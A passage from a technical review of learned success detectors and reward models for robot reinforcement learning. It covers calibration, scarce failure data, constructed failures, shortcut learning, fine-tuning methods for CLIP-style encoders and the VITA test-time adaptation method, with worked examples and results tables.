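A threshold of 0.85 means little unless the classifier is calibrated. For example, 80% of the images to which it gives a probability of 0.8 should show success. Calibration is harder with a small training set because the encoder can fit a few hundred images almost perfectly and may then give extreme probabilities to new images as well.

Temperature scaling corrects the overall level of confidence after training. *RoboJev* applies it to the two numbers that the model computes for the answers "true" and "false". A CLIP-style encoder can do the same with two sentences. If $z_1$ is $\kappa$ times the score for "the drawer is open" and $z_0$ is $\kappa$ times the score for "the drawer is closed", then

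$$p = \frac{e^{z_1/T}}{e^{z_1/T}+e^{z_0/T}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_1-z_0)/T}}$$

A temperature $T$ above 1 pulls every probability towards 0.5. The researcher freezes the encoder and picks the $T$ that gives the lowest cross-entropy on labelled examples held out of training. (*RoboJev* also fits a small offset for each answer.)

Suppose there are 20 held-out images and $\kappa$ is 100. On ten of them, "open" scores 0.04 higher than "closed", so the difference $z_1 - z_0$ is 4 and the probability is 0.98. On the other ten, the difference is -4 and the probability is 0.02. The drawer is actually open in eight of the first ten images and two of the second ten. The best temperature is $4/\ln 4 = 2.89$, which changes the probabilities to 0.80 and 0.20 and lowers the average loss from 0.82 to 0.50. With a threshold of 0.85, the uncalibrated classifier rewards all ten images in the first group, including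 two closed drawers. The calibrated classifier correctly rewards none of them, because images in that group are only 80% likely to be successes.

Temperature scaling doesn't change how images rank, so it can't fix a classifier that confuses near misses with successes. How well it calibrates probabilities also depends on the data. *RoboJev* uses a single temperature of 0.9, which makes its probabilities slightly more extreme. It reports the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between predicted probability and actual success rate across ten probability bins. The error was 0.032 on new recordings from a robot and environment that also appeared in training, and 0.148 on recordings from other labs, where the probabilities were often too low.

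Like precision, calibration depends on how common success is. Half of the 20 images in the example show an open drawer, so the probabilities would be far too high for an untrained arm that almost never opens it. A researcher who knows the true share of successes can correct this by changing the offset $b$, but the share rises as the policy learns.

### Too few failures

Robot datasets consist mostly of successes, because people record them to teach policies. The largest source for *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) is Open X-Embodiment, a collection of about a million robot recordings. Lee and colleagues gave every recording they took from it the top score. Videos of people also contain few failures. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Adapt2Reward* that a model trained on such videos can tell closing a drawer from opening one, yet may not notice that the drawer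 is still partly open.

Suppose 950 of 1,000 recordings are successes. Accuracy is misleading here, just as it is when successes are rare, so *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) reports the share of failed episodes that a detector catches. A common fix is to give the rarer class more weight in the loss. With weights inversely proportional to frequency, each success would count 0.53 times and each failure 10 times. *RoboJev* caps the weights at 4, so the 50 failures would count as 200 examples in total and the successes as 500. The weights keep the classifier from ignoring failures, but they don't add examples of kinds of failure missing from those 50.

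### Adding a few failed attempts

*Robot Fine-Tuning Made Easy* (Yang, Mark and colleagues, 2023) introduces RoboFuME, a system that gets most of its failures from successful demonstrations. It labels the last three frames of each demonstration as successes and all earlier frames as failures, so failures outnumber successes. For example, 50 demonstrations of 50 frames each would give 150 success frames and 2,350 failure frames. Most of those failures are easy to tell from successes because they show the arm still on its way. For each real-robot task, the researchers therefore added fewer than 20 recordings of failed attempts to 50 demonstrations of the task and 50 of its reverse, such as taking the pot back out of the sink.

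The model is MiniGPT-4, which generates answers to questions about images. GPT-4 first turns the task name into a question, such as "is green cabbage placed in the sink?", and the reward is 1 if "yes" is a more probable answer than "no". The researchers found MiniGPT-4's answers unsatisfactory without fine-tuning. After fine-tuning it, they had a pretrained policy practise with this reward on a real arm for 30,000 steps, or two to four hours. The policy improved on all five tasks. Over 20 trials, its success rate rose from 40% to 95% at placing a lid on a pot and from 60% to 80% at covering a cube with a cloth.

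On three tasks they also compared the rewards with a hand-written check. The last column below, calculated from their error rates and not in their paper, gives the accuracy of a classifier that always answers "no".

| Task | Failures rewarded | Successes missed | Accuracy | Precision | Accuracy of always "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covering a cube | 6.3% | 80.9% | 89.4% | 15.3% | about 94% |
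| Folding a cloth | 1.2% | 59.8% | 84.1% | 92.0% | about 75% |
| Moving a pot | 6.1% | 81.3% | 86.9% | 24.3% | about 91% |

For two of the tasks, the reward is less accurate than never giving a reward. When the arm was covering the cube, 85% of the rewards it received were wrong, yet the policy improved. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the model rarely rewarding failures. Their training method probably helped too. The policy started out competent, and an extra loss kept it close to the demonstrated actions, which they found made it less likely to exploit false rewards. An agent starting from random movements would not have this protection.

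In one simulated task, they trained a small image network from scratch on the same labelled data, and its reward didn't improve the policy. The VIP reward also failed because the agent exploited its false positives. Pretraining therefore mattered in this comparison, which did not include a fine-tuned CLIP. The labelling scheme doesn't depend on the generative model, so the same frames and the cross-entropy loss above could be used to train a CLIP-style encoder.

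### Grouping failures with learned prompts

*Adapt2Reward* uses more labels (560 simulated videos of successes and failures per task) and contrastive losses that better suit a CLIP-style encoder. Yang and colleagues started with Singularity, a video-language model whose training included about 220,000 videos of people handling objects, and trained it further on videos of both people and robots.

They argue that plain cross-entropy makes the model overconfident with so little robot data, because it learns to score the training successes highly and everything else low. On a task outside the training data, their cross-entropy version gave high rewards to failed attempts. The formula could be part of the problem. As printed, it applies the sigmoid directly to the cosine, with no scale or offset, and puts the logarithm in the wrong place in the term for failures. A reimplementation should use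 the version given above.

Their alternative sorts failures by type. At the end of each pass through the data, a clustering algorithm divides a task's failed videos into three groups according to their vectors. Each group has a failure prompt, which is a short sequence of trainable vectors that the program puts in front of the embedded task sentence. Nobody has to describe the groups in words. If $v$ is the vector of a failed video, $t$ the vector of the plain sentence, and $f_k$ the vector of the sentence with failure prompt $k$, the loss for a video in group $k^*$ is

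$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln\frac{e^{v\cdot f_{k^*}/\tau}}{e^{v\cdot t/\tau}+\sum_k e^{v\cdot f_k/\tau}}$$

The paper prints the fraction without the negative logarithm. Suppose a video of a gripper beside a closed drawer scores 0.27 against "open the drawer", 0.26 against its own failure text and 0.24 against each of the other two texts, with $\tau = 0.01$. The probability is 0.68 for "open the drawer" and only 0.25 for the video's own failure text, so the loss, the negative logarithm of the latter, is 1.38. Training lowers the first score and raises the second. For successful videos, the failure texts are additional wrong captions. As in InfoNCE, the loss depends only on differences between scores, so a threshold still has to come from held-out labels.

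The failures came from random exploration and from near misses, which the researchers produced by adding noise to successful movements or by recording partly successful agents. Using both sources gave better results than either alone.

To test new tasks, they trained on robot videos of three tasks and measured success on four others, with a planner that chose actions by the reward, as in the LIV tests. Choosing actions at random succeeded 15.3% of the time. LIV, which they fine-tuned on successes only, is the strongest earlier method in most of the comparison:

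| Training videos | Fine-tuned LIV | *Adapt2Reward* |
|---|---|---|
| Robots, three tasks | 27.6% | 29.9% |
| Plus people doing the same three tasks | 36.3% | 44.7% |
| Plus people doing three more tasks | 38.8% | 69.3% |
| Plus people doing six more tasks | 39.0% | 67.0% |

When the model trained only on robot videos, labelled failures gave a lead of about two points. Large gains on new tasks appeared only when it also trained on varied videos of people. A researcher who fine-tunes CLIP on a few hundred successes and failures from one robot cell will probably get a detector for those tasks. Keeping some general image-text data in the training should help if the detector has to handle new sentences.

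All these losses compare video vectors with text vectors, so they could also train CLIP, with a frame or clip vector replacing the video vector. Unlike CLIP, Singularity also has a network that combines video and text before scoring them, and the results may depend partly on that network.

### Turning successes into failures

Recording failures takes robot time, so several methods construct them from successful videos. Lee and colleagues pair a successful video with a different instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot on the stove becomes a partial success if the instruction is to place the pepper on the shelf, and a complete failure if it is to clean the pot. They also keep the original instruction and cut the video off before the robot finishes.

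One language model describes the video and plans new instructions that the robot would have failed to different degrees. Another writes the instructions for scores from 1 (no progress) to 4 (one minor requirement missed), with 5 meaning complete success. A final check discards examples whose score doesn't match the video. The remaining examples and RoboArena, a set of real robot trials scored by people, make up 45,072 training examples. Two generative models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, were fine-tuned on these examples to predict an episode's score from its video and instruction.

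They chose graded scores over success labels after an experiment on three simulated tasks. Policies learned nearly as fast with a learned progress score as with the true reward, but much more slowly with a learned yes-or-no reward.

On their test set, which people checked by hand, the 8-billion-parameter model was off by 0.67 points on average, compared with 0.89 for the same model before fine-tuning. They also trained the smaller model without some of the constructed examples:

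| Training data | Average error, all 23 test sources | Average error, RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Without cut videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| Without any constructed failures | 1.450 | 0.797 |

The constructed failures cut the overall error by about 40%, but 22 of the 23 test sources contain only successful demonstrations and failures that the same procedure constructed from them. On RoboArena, the remaining source, which has real robot failures, the constructed failures made no difference. All three versions had trained on other RoboArena failures, so they may not have needed more. Constructed failures look like a useful substitute when there are no real ones, but this experiment doesn't show that they help when real ones are available.

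The real-robot test is stronger evidence, because it used the score to train policies. Starting from a policy pretrained on other recordings, the researchers ran 6,000 steps of reinforcement learning with each reward on two tasks, in scenes that the reward model hadn't seen, then tested each policy in 20 trials:

| Reward | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
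| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| *RoboReward*, 8 billion parameters | 50% | 80% |
| A person's success labels | 75% | 90% |

The researchers used Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model built for reasoning about robots, without further training. It gave 5 out of 5 to an episode in which the gripper ended up to the right of the handle with the drawer still closed, the same false positive that Fu and colleagues found with a contrastive encoder. When the researchers prompted it to describe that video, its output described the fingers closing around the handle and pulling. Evidently, a larger model with more general knowledge can still make this mistake.

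In ReWiND, Zhang and colleagues construct failures by cutting a demonstration at a random frame and appending the preceding frames in reverse. A video of a robot grasping a cup then looks as if the robot grasped the cup and dropped it. For a ten-frame video cut at frame 6 and rewound three frames, the targets for predicted progress are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. Videos with the wrong instruction get a target of 0 for every frame. The model is a small trained network that takes the vectors from a frozen image encoder and a frozen text encoder and outputs one number for each frame, based on all the frames so far. It is neither contrastive nor generative.

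The researchers tested the ReWiND reward on 17 simulated tasks that weren't in the training data, using it to rank recordings of failures, near misses and successes. The rank correlation with the correct order was 0.82, and it dropped to 0.56 without the rewound videos. Without the 100 demonstrations from the target domain, five for each of 20 tasks, it fell to 0.18, even though the model still trained on a large general robot dataset. LIV scored -0.32 without fine-tuning and 0.47 with it. On a real two-armed robot, an hour of practice with the ReWiND reward raised average success on five tasks from 12% to 68%.

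In these experiments, a person still told the robot when it had succeeded. The researchers considered using a threshold on predicted progress instead, but the range of predictions differed too much between new tasks. The model can still give rising rewards to a failing robot, as the *Position* paper found.

CLIP-style encoders can use some of these constructions more easily than others. A mismatched instruction is a hard negative caption, so it fits directly into a contrastive batch. Cutting a video short gives a single-image encoder an earlier frame labeled "not done", as in RoboFuME. Rewinding a video gives it no new information, because each rewound frame keeps the progress target it had the first time. Only a model that takes several frames as input can detect that the cup is going down again.

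### Shortcuts and new policies

A classifier can reach a low loss without learning what success looks like. If a team records all its successes on Monday, with a person steering the arm, and all its failures on Thursday, with a policy in control, the classifier can separate them by the lighting in the room, or by the camera angle if someone moved the camera in between. Mismatched instructions prevent this kind of shortcut because the same video appears as both a success and a failure. Cut videos also keep the background the same, but the classifier can learn to recognise the arm's final position, which appears in every complete video and is missing from most of the cut ones. As with demonstrations, only recorded near misses correct this.

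Changes to the scene reveal some of these shortcuts. Yang and colleagues trained policies on the *Adapt2Reward* score in simulated tabletop tasks after moving the camera. Success at pushing a box onto a book dropped by 12 points, and by 32 points when they added objects to the scene instead. Success dropped less on the other tasks, and the added objects did not affect success at moving one box away from another.

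A new policy creates a harder problem, because it can reach states unlike any in the labelled data, and reinforcement learning steers it towards those that the classifier wrongly rewards. RoboFuME mentions this exploitation as a known problem with classifier rewards.

A random split of frames into training and test sets hides all of this. Holding out whole episodes, as for the caption threshold, is better, and holding out whole scenes, objects or policies is better still. The results of *RoboJev* show how much the choice matters. Chen fine-tuned it on 52,598 episodes with low-rank tuning, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest frozen. He then compared it with the model he had started from, using the same ten frames. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on successes and the accuracy on failures:

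| Test recordings | Episodes | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar robot and environment, new recording sessions | 268 | 88.1% | 95.2% |
| The part of these from two tasks absent from training | 80 | 91.3% | 92.5% |
| Other labs and robots | 459 | 79.4% | 78.2% |

On the two new tasks, the gain is one episode out of 80. In other labs there was no gain, and a version trained without the extra loss that keeps predictions close to the original model's did worse, with a ROC-AUC of 0.847 instead of 0.890. Fine-tuning made the model better at judging videos of that robot but not robot videos in general. Testing only on new sessions would not have shown this limit. The improvement may still be enough for a reward in a single target domain, provided that the scene stays the same.

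Chen didn't split the recordings by policy, although one of his sources contains attempts by seven policies. He also hasn't tested the model as a reward for training. ReWiND comes closest to a split by policy. Its reward model trained on demonstrations from a scripted policy, and its ranking test used recordings of agents at different stages of learning.

A small lab can run such a test by setting aside every recording from its newest policy, training the classifier on the rest, and counting how many of the new policy's failures the classifier marks as successes. If it marks none of 30 failures as successes, its true error rate on failures could still be almost 10%, and it takes about 300 failures without an error to bring that limit down to 1%. Even then, the policy keeps changing once training resumes, so some methods continue to collect labels from the agent's own episodes.

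## Deciding how much of the model to update

Whether the training loss comes from captions, frame order or success labels, the researcher has to decide which weights to update. CLIP's ViT-B/32 model has roughly 88 million weights in its image network and 63 million in its text network, while a robot cell may supply only a thousand labelled images. Too small an update may leave the reward unable to distinguish a gripper beside the handle from one on it, while too large an update can make the encoder memorise the thousand images or lose much of what it learned from the web.

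### A head on a frozen encoder

The smallest change leaves both networks frozen and trains a projection head, a small network that takes the encoder's vector and outputs a new one. With a linear head on the image side, the reward becomes

$$r_t = \cos(u, M v_t)$$

where $M$ is a matrix that training adjusts. Vectors from ViT-B/32 have 512 numbers, so $M$ has 512 × 512 = 262,144 weights. If $M$ starts as the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, training starts from the zero-shot reward. Fu and colleagues train heads of this general kind while the policy is learning.

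A program can compute each image's vector once, store it and train the head on the stored vectors. Bensaid, Ben Ayed and colleagues (2026), in *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models*, trained linear classifiers this way in 0.1 seconds per dataset on average, with one consumer graphics card. They also add a penalty to the loss that keeps the classifier near its starting point when labels are scarce:

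$$\frac{\lambda_0}{2n}\,\lVert W - W_0 \rVert^2$$

Here $W$ is the matrix of classifier weights, $W_0$ contains the scaled text vectors that make up the zero-shot classifier, $n$ is the number of labelled images per class, and $\lambda_0$ sets the strength of the pull towards $W_0$. This pull weakens as $n$ grows.

Bensaid and colleagues also work out how many labelled images a sentence is worth. They assume that the images of a class scatter around a centre with variance $\sigma^2$, and that the sentence's vector misses this centre with variance $\tau^2$. With $\bar x$ as the average image vector and $t$ as the sentence's vector, the best estimate of the centre is

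$$\hat m = \frac{n\bar x + \kappa t}{n+\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}$$

A sentence describing a state counts as $\kappa$ extra images of that state. For contrastive encoders, $\kappa$ has been measured at 4 to 8 on ordinary photo benchmarks. With $\kappa = 4$ and 16 labelled images of an open drawer, the sentence "the drawer is open" gets 4/20, or 20%, of the weight. On simulator images, $\kappa$ should be lower because the sentence's vector probably lies further from the image vectors.

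A head can only use what is in the vector, so if the image network gives nearly the same vector to a gripper touching the handle and a gripper just short of it, no head will separate them reliably. *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026) trained a robot policy on DINOv2, an image network that learns without text. The policy succeeded in 97.0% of trials on a simulated benchmark when training also adjusted DINOv2, and in 77.2% when DINOv2 stayed frozen. A network trained from random weights reached 78.1%, so pretraining helped only when the weights could change. The loss from freezing may be smaller for a reward, because choosing exact movements probably takes more visual detail than judging whether a drawer is open.

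Replacing the encoder can help more than adapting it. With 16 labelled images per class, Bensaid and colleagues' classifier averaged 81.4% accuracy on frozen CLIP ViT-B/16, and the best published result they found for any method that adapts this CLIP model was 86.8%. Their classifier averaged 91.4% on PE-Core-L, a larger, newer encoder that was also frozen. These are photo benchmarks, and nobody in this literature has run the same comparison on rewards for contact tasks.

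### Low-rank updates

*LoRA* (2021), a paper on adapting large language models, introduced a way to change weights inside a network without training all of them. For a layer with weight matrix $W$, it keeps $W$ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

For a layer with $n_{\text{in}}$ inputs and $n_{\text{out}}$ outputs, $A$ is an $r \times n_{\text{in}}$ matrix and $B$ is an $n_{\text{out}} \times r$ matrix. The rank $r$ is small, and $\alpha$ is a fixed scale. $B$ starts at zero, so the network computes the same outputs as the original CLIP model when training begins.

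Full tuning of the layer changes $n_{\text{in}} \times n_{\text{out}}$ weights, while LoRA trains $r(n_{\text{in}} + n_{\text{out}})$. For a 768 × 768 matrix in ViT-B/32 and a rank of 8, full tuning changes 589,824 weights and LoRA trains 12,288, or about 2% as many. *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* (Xia, 2026) adds such updates to two matrices in each of the image network's 12 blocks, for a total of 294,912 weights. The linear head above has nearly as many weights but acts on the image network's output, whereas LoRA acts inside the network and can change which details reach the final vector.

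How much of the model is updated seems to matter. *Kernel-Based Steering of CLIP with Vision-Language Model Preferences* (2026) trained CLIP to match target similarities for properties of dog pictures, such as breed, colour and pose. Agreement with the targets averaged 0.621 for a linear head, 0.759 for a head with a hidden layer and 0.816 for LoRA. On dog breeds absent from training, these methods improved image retrieval over CLIP without this training by 13.9, 22.8 and 38.1 points respectively. LoRA would not have transferred best if it had merely memorised the training pictures.

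An even smaller change inside the network is to tune only its normalisation layers, which rescale and shift the signals between other layers. These layers have about 40,000 weights in ViT-B/32's image network. *Improving Generalization of Language-Conditioned Robot Manipulation* (2025) tunes them, along with some of the constant offsets in the text network, for a real robot arm.

### One network, both, and what full tuning costs

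In a language reward, the sentence stays the same while the images look unfamiliar, so it makes sense to tune the image network and freeze the text network. Sentences that were not in the tuning data then keep their original CLIP vectors. Tuning only the text network has the same limit as training only a head, because the image vectors don't change. Xiao and colleagues tuned both networks for DIAL.

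Xia compares four amounts of tuning on the image side, with the text network frozen throughout. Each run made six passes through about 1,600 images from EuroSAT, a dataset of satellite images labelled by land use. To measure forgetting, Xia tested the tuned network on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photos of 100 kinds of object, without training on it, and divided the accuracy by that of the original CLIP.

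| Weights that change | Accuracy on satellite images | Zero-shot accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier on frozen features | 85.1% | all |
| Last block of the image network | 88.6% | 97.1% |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 95.2% | 86.4% |
| Whole image network | 97.2% | 41.2% |

Full tuning reduced CLIP's accuracy on the object photos from 61% to about 25%. A high learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, made the loss worse. Full tuning kept 55.0% of the zero-shot accuracy at the lowest rate Xia tried and 3.7% at the highest.

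People usually warn against full tuning on small datasets because it overfits, and *Language-Aware Information Maximization for Transductive Few-Shot CLIP* (2025) describes its tendency to produce degenerate solutions as well known. This did not happen in Xia's runs, at least on test images from the same collection. Full tuning was the most accurate on satellite images, and on traffic signs it reached 94.6% against 80.8% for LoRA. LoRA's best learning rate was the highest one available for every dataset, so it may have needed more training. The study is also small and covers only one family of models. Still, a robot cell where success depends on a few pixels is more like the traffic signs than the pictures of cats and dogs, where LoRA was slightly ahead.

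Xia's comparison used test images from the same source as its training images, so it can't reveal overfitting that appears only when the lighting, the objects or the policy change.

Forgetting, by contrast, happens because the loss contains only target images, so nothing in it keeps the vectors of other images from changing. Whether this harms a reward depends on how people will use it. A robot that only opens one drawer doesn't need an encoder that recognises bicycles. But if someone later types "put the mug in the drawer" and no training image showed a mug, the reward depends on what CLIP learned from the web. Broader training data should reduce the damage, but when *CLIP-FMoE* (2026) fine-tuned a larger CLIP on a general collection of detailed photo captions, the model's average zero-shot accuracy still fell by nearly 4%.

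### Limiting the damage

A head that starts from random weights makes large, arbitrary errors at first, and if the encoder trains at the same time, those errors change the encoder too. The remedy is to train the head alone first. *Textual Planning with Explicit Latent Transitions* (2026) tested this on a text encoder that has to identify the state an action leads to. With the encoder frozen, the right answer ranked first in 25.6% of cases. LoRA from the start raised this to 39.6%, and LoRA after training the head raised it to 41.7%. On a harder split the figures were 3.8%, 6.2% and 9.3%. Across nine combinations of domain and random seed, training the head first never did worse than the frozen encoder, while LoRA from the start did worse in two. The benefit should be smaller for a reward that keeps CLIP's cosine score, since that reward already works before training and has no random head.

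Averaging the old and new weights requires no further training:

$$\theta(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1$$

Here $\theta_0$ are CLIP's original weights and $\theta_1$ the fine-tuned ones. In Xia's satellite experiment, averaging the two equally raised the zero-shot accuracy kept after full fine-tuning from 43.9% to 90.8%, while accuracy on the satellite images was still 94.5%. Both results are about as good as LoRA's. *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging* (2025) applies merging to robot policies. *MERGETUNE* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) continues training a fine-tuned model until it has low-loss paths to both the original and the fine-tuned weights. For a reward, the mixing weight $\alpha$ should be chosen by precision on held-out episodes, and the success threshold has to be set again, as after any fine-tuning.

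A third remedy penalises drift from the original model during training. Bensaid and colleagues penalise the squared distance between a classifier's weights and their original values, and the same penalty can cover every weight in the encoder. But distance in weights is a crude measure of forgetting. Xia found that tuning only the last block at a high learning rate moved the weights further than gentler tuning of the whole network, yet kept 83.8% of zero-shot accuracy, compared with 22.3% for the whole network. Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, penalise changes in the image vectors instead. They first train a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks each vector into a small number of recognisable features, on the original CLIP. They then add a penalty when fine-tuning adds or removes features. This method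 matches or beats the best earlier methods on ImageNet, a standard photo benchmark, and on altered versions of it.

Researchers can also detect forgetting early without labels. Xia runs a few hundred target images through the original and tuned networks and computes CKA, which is 1 when both networks arrange the images in the same way and falls as they diverge. After the first of six training passes, the ranking of 48 runs by CKA had a correlation of 0.96 with their final ranking by how much zero-shot accuracy they kept. Researchers could therefore drop the worst settings after one pass. The correlation held on two other datasets, though always with the same short training schedule.

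### Updating a small module during the episode

All these methods change the weights before the reward is used and then freeze them. In *VITA*, Ziakas and Russo (2025) instead update a small module at every frame while the robot acts, without labels. They leave CLIP frozen and carry the module's changes over from frame to frame. According to *Test-Time Spectrum-Aware Latent Steering for Zero-Shot Generalization in Vision-Language Models*, other test-time methods for CLIP mostly adapt to one unlabelled image at a time and typically have to compute gradients through large encoders or alter core parts of the model.

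For each frame $o_t$ and task sentence $g$, the program joins CLIP's image vector and text vector into one list of 1,024 numbers, $z_t$. Three trained matrices, $P_K$, $P_V$ and $P_Q$, each shorten this list to 64 numbers. A small two-layer network $f$ with weights $\theta$ then tries to turn one shortened version into another:

$$\ell_{\text{self}} = \lVert f(P_K z_t;\, \theta_{t-1}) - P_V z_t \rVert^2$$

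The target comes from the frame itself, so nobody has to label anything, and such a loss is called self-supervised. The program takes one gradient step with step size $\eta$ and uses the updated network to estimate progress:

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta\,\nabla_\theta\, \ell_{\text{self}}, \qquad V_t = h\big(f(P_Q z_t;\, \theta_t)\big)$$

Here $h$ is a small frozen network that predicts task progress, from 0 at the start to 1 at completion.

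A toy version with single numbers shows where the memory comes from. Let $f$ multiply its input by $\theta$, let all three matrices turn every frame into the number 1, and start at $\theta_0 = 0$ with $\eta = 0.1$. The loss is $(\theta - 1)^2$ and its gradient is $2(\theta - 1)$, so $\theta$ becomes 0.2 after one frame, 0.36 after two and 0.49 after three. The output rises each time even though the frames are identical, because $\theta$ depends on the frames that came before. A head that scores one frame at a time has no such memory.

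The toy version also shows a danger, because it has learned to count frames and its prediction would rise just as steadily for a robot standing still.

### Training VITA

The self-supervised loss is useful only if an update that lowers it also improves the progress estimate. VITA is trained for this with meta-learning, which here means learning how to update. Each training pass runs through part of a demonstration and updates $\theta$ at every frame, just as it would be updated in use. It then compares the estimates with the true positions in the video, $t/T$ for frame $t$ of $T$, and computes gradients back through all the updates. These gradients adjust the starting weights $\theta_0$, the three matrices and $h$. The total loss is the squared error of the estimates plus half the self-supervised loss.

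The training data are 2,986 expert demonstrations of picking up and placing objects. One type of robot arm recorded all of them, in four versions of the same toy kitchen. Neighbouring frames look alike, and Ziakas and Russo worried that the model would overfit to pictures typical of the end of a task. They therefore train on eight stretches of eight frames from each video, choosing the ones that differ most from the rest. A stretch $w$ gets the score

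$$s(w) = \sum_{v} \lVert w - v \rVert^2$$

where the sum runs over all stretches in the video, and the eight highest scores win.

The step size matters a lot. On validation data, one step of size 0.1 per frame gave a VOC (the rank correlation between predicted progress and frame order) of 0.783, compared with 0.225 for a step size of 0.001 and 0.299 for 1.0. At 0.001, the module hardly changes, so it has almost no memory.

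### What memory gained, and what the updates gained

Ziakas and Russo compared VITA with six alternatives on ten sets of expert videos, one from the training kitchen and nine with changes. "Raw CLIP" is the cosine score, and "neutral sentence" is Rocamonde and colleagues' version of it. "Head" is a small network on frozen CLIP, trained on the same demonstrations to predict progress from one frame. "Recurrent" replaces VITA's module with a recurrent network, which carries forward a summary of earlier frames but keeps its weights fixed in use. GVL, Ma and colleagues' generative model, ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024) with and without one worked example. The last row averages the nine changed sets and is not in the paper.

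| Test videos | Raw CLIP | Neutral sentence | Head | GVL | GVL, one example | Recurrent | VITA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training kitchen, pick and place | 0.038 | 0.029 | 0.251 | 0.269 | 0.252 | 0.773 | 0.782 |
| New place: by a laundry machine | 0.017 | 0.033 | 0.149 | 0.305 | 0.272 | 0.676 | 0.725 |
| New place: folding on a dark table | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.152 | 0.326 | 0.318 | 0.674 | 0.709 |
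| New place: folding on a folding table | 0.108 | 0.099 | 0.162 | 0.331 | 0.387 | 0.693 | 0.658 |
| New place: folding on a robot desk | 0.095 | 0.055 | 0.126 | 0.372 | 0.406 | 0.726 | 0.606 |
| New place: sweeping in a tray | -0.129 | -0.226 | 0.148 | 0.158 | 0.150 | 0.434 | 0.490 |
| New robot: pick and place | 0.042 | -0.041 | 0.149 | 0.258 | 0.211 | 0.856 | 0.820 |
| New robot: stacking | 0.035 | 0.046 | 0.099 | 0.254 | 0.277 | 0.667 | 0.708 |
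| New robot and place: stacking | 0.026 | 0.028 | 0.049 | 0.212 | 0.249 | 0.674 | 0.698 |
| New robot and place: drawer | 0.023 | 0.041 | 0.211 | 0.329 | 0.316 | 0.747 | 0.695 |
| Average of the nine changed sets | 0.028 | 0.012 | 0.138 | 0.283 | 0.287 | 0.683 | 0.679 |

In the training kitchen, the frame-wise head raised VOC from 0.038 to 0.251, and giving the model a memory raised it to 0.773. Updating the weights while the model was in use added another 0.009. The head had a projection eight times larger than VITA's and was trained for ten times as many steps, so its lower score probably isn't due to a lack of capacity.

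Any advantage of test-time updates should appear in unfamiliar places and on unfamiliar robots. VITA beat the recurrent network on five of the nine changed sets and lost on four, but its average was 0.679 against the recurrent network's 0.683. VITA did better at sweeping and stacking, and the recurrent network did better at the drawer and two of the three folding tasks. That pattern may be real, but the table doesn't include the spread between training runs, and five out of nine is about what chance would produce. Ziakas and Russo describe VITA as ahead on six of ten sets, which is correct but makes the difference sound larger than it is.

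VITA's own ablation also shows that adapting to the current frame did not help without the memory. Resetting the module to $\theta_0$ before every frame, so that each update used only the current frame, lowered VOC in the training kitchen to 0.192, below the head's 0.251. On all nine other sets, VOC was well below VITA's.

A high VOC from a model with memory is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a program that ignored the images and counted frames would score a perfect 1 on every video here. *RoboValue* found that some models scored well on forward progress and memory but responded poorly when the task moved backwards.

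### Failed attempts and the Meta-World test

Ziakas and Russo have one check that the rewards do more than count frames. They scored videos of a heavily randomised controller in the training kitchen, in five sets grouped by type of object, and counted the sets in which expert videos had a higher average VOC than these. A model that only counted frames would score 1 on both kinds of video, so it would pass on none of the sets. They also trained policies on Meta-World with rewards from the same models, none of which had been trained on simulated data. The project page, *VITA* (2026), lists both results. The Meta-World figures are average returns after dropping the top and bottom quarters, with 95% intervals.

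| Reward | Sets passed, out of 5 | Return on ten Meta-World tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Raw CLIP | 2 | 0.760 (0.722 to 0.791) |
| Neutral sentence | 0 | 0.746 (0.718 to 0.771) |
| Head | 4 | 0.785 (0.759 to 0.809) |
| GVL, both versions | 5 | not tested |
| Recurrent | 4 | 0.777 (0.734 to 0.814) |
| VITA | 5 | 0.815 (0.785 to 0.838) |
| Meta-World's hand-written reward | not tested | 0.779 (0.750 to 0.804) |

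VITA passed all five sets, so it isn't merely counting. It did so partly because of how its training stretches were chosen, as it passed four sets with randomly chosen stretches and at most two with all overlapping stretches. But it passed only one more set than the recurrent network. The randomised videos also came with vague instructions such as "Move the cloth", because nobody had annotated them properly, and a vague instruction could lower VOC by itself. A lower VOC also doesn't mean a lower reward, because VOC only compares frames within a video. A failed attempt could have its frames in a poor order and still end with as high a score as a success.

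VITA has the highest return on Meta-World, but its interval overlaps those of the head, the recurrent network and the hand-written reward. The returns for all the rewards lie between 0.746 and 0.815. Raw CLIP, whose VOC on robot videos was close to zero, came within 0.02 of the hand-written reward. The differences are probably small because the agents were trained by offline reinforcement learning, which means they learned from fixed recordings and never tried their own actions. The recordings were 20 expert demonstrations per task, so even a poor reward mostly led the agent to copy an expert. When Fu and colleagues' agents learned by trial and error from the raw score on the same benchmark, none of them succeeded. An agent trained offline has no chance to find the spot beside the closed door, and the test does not show whether an agent could exploit VITA by waiting while the estimate climbs.

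Ziakas and Russo note that changing a reward model at every step may be unsafe in deployment. These updates also complicate reinforcement learning, because the same image can get a different value depending on the frames before it, and a policy that observes only the current image can't predict its own reward.

### Whether this is "zero-shot"

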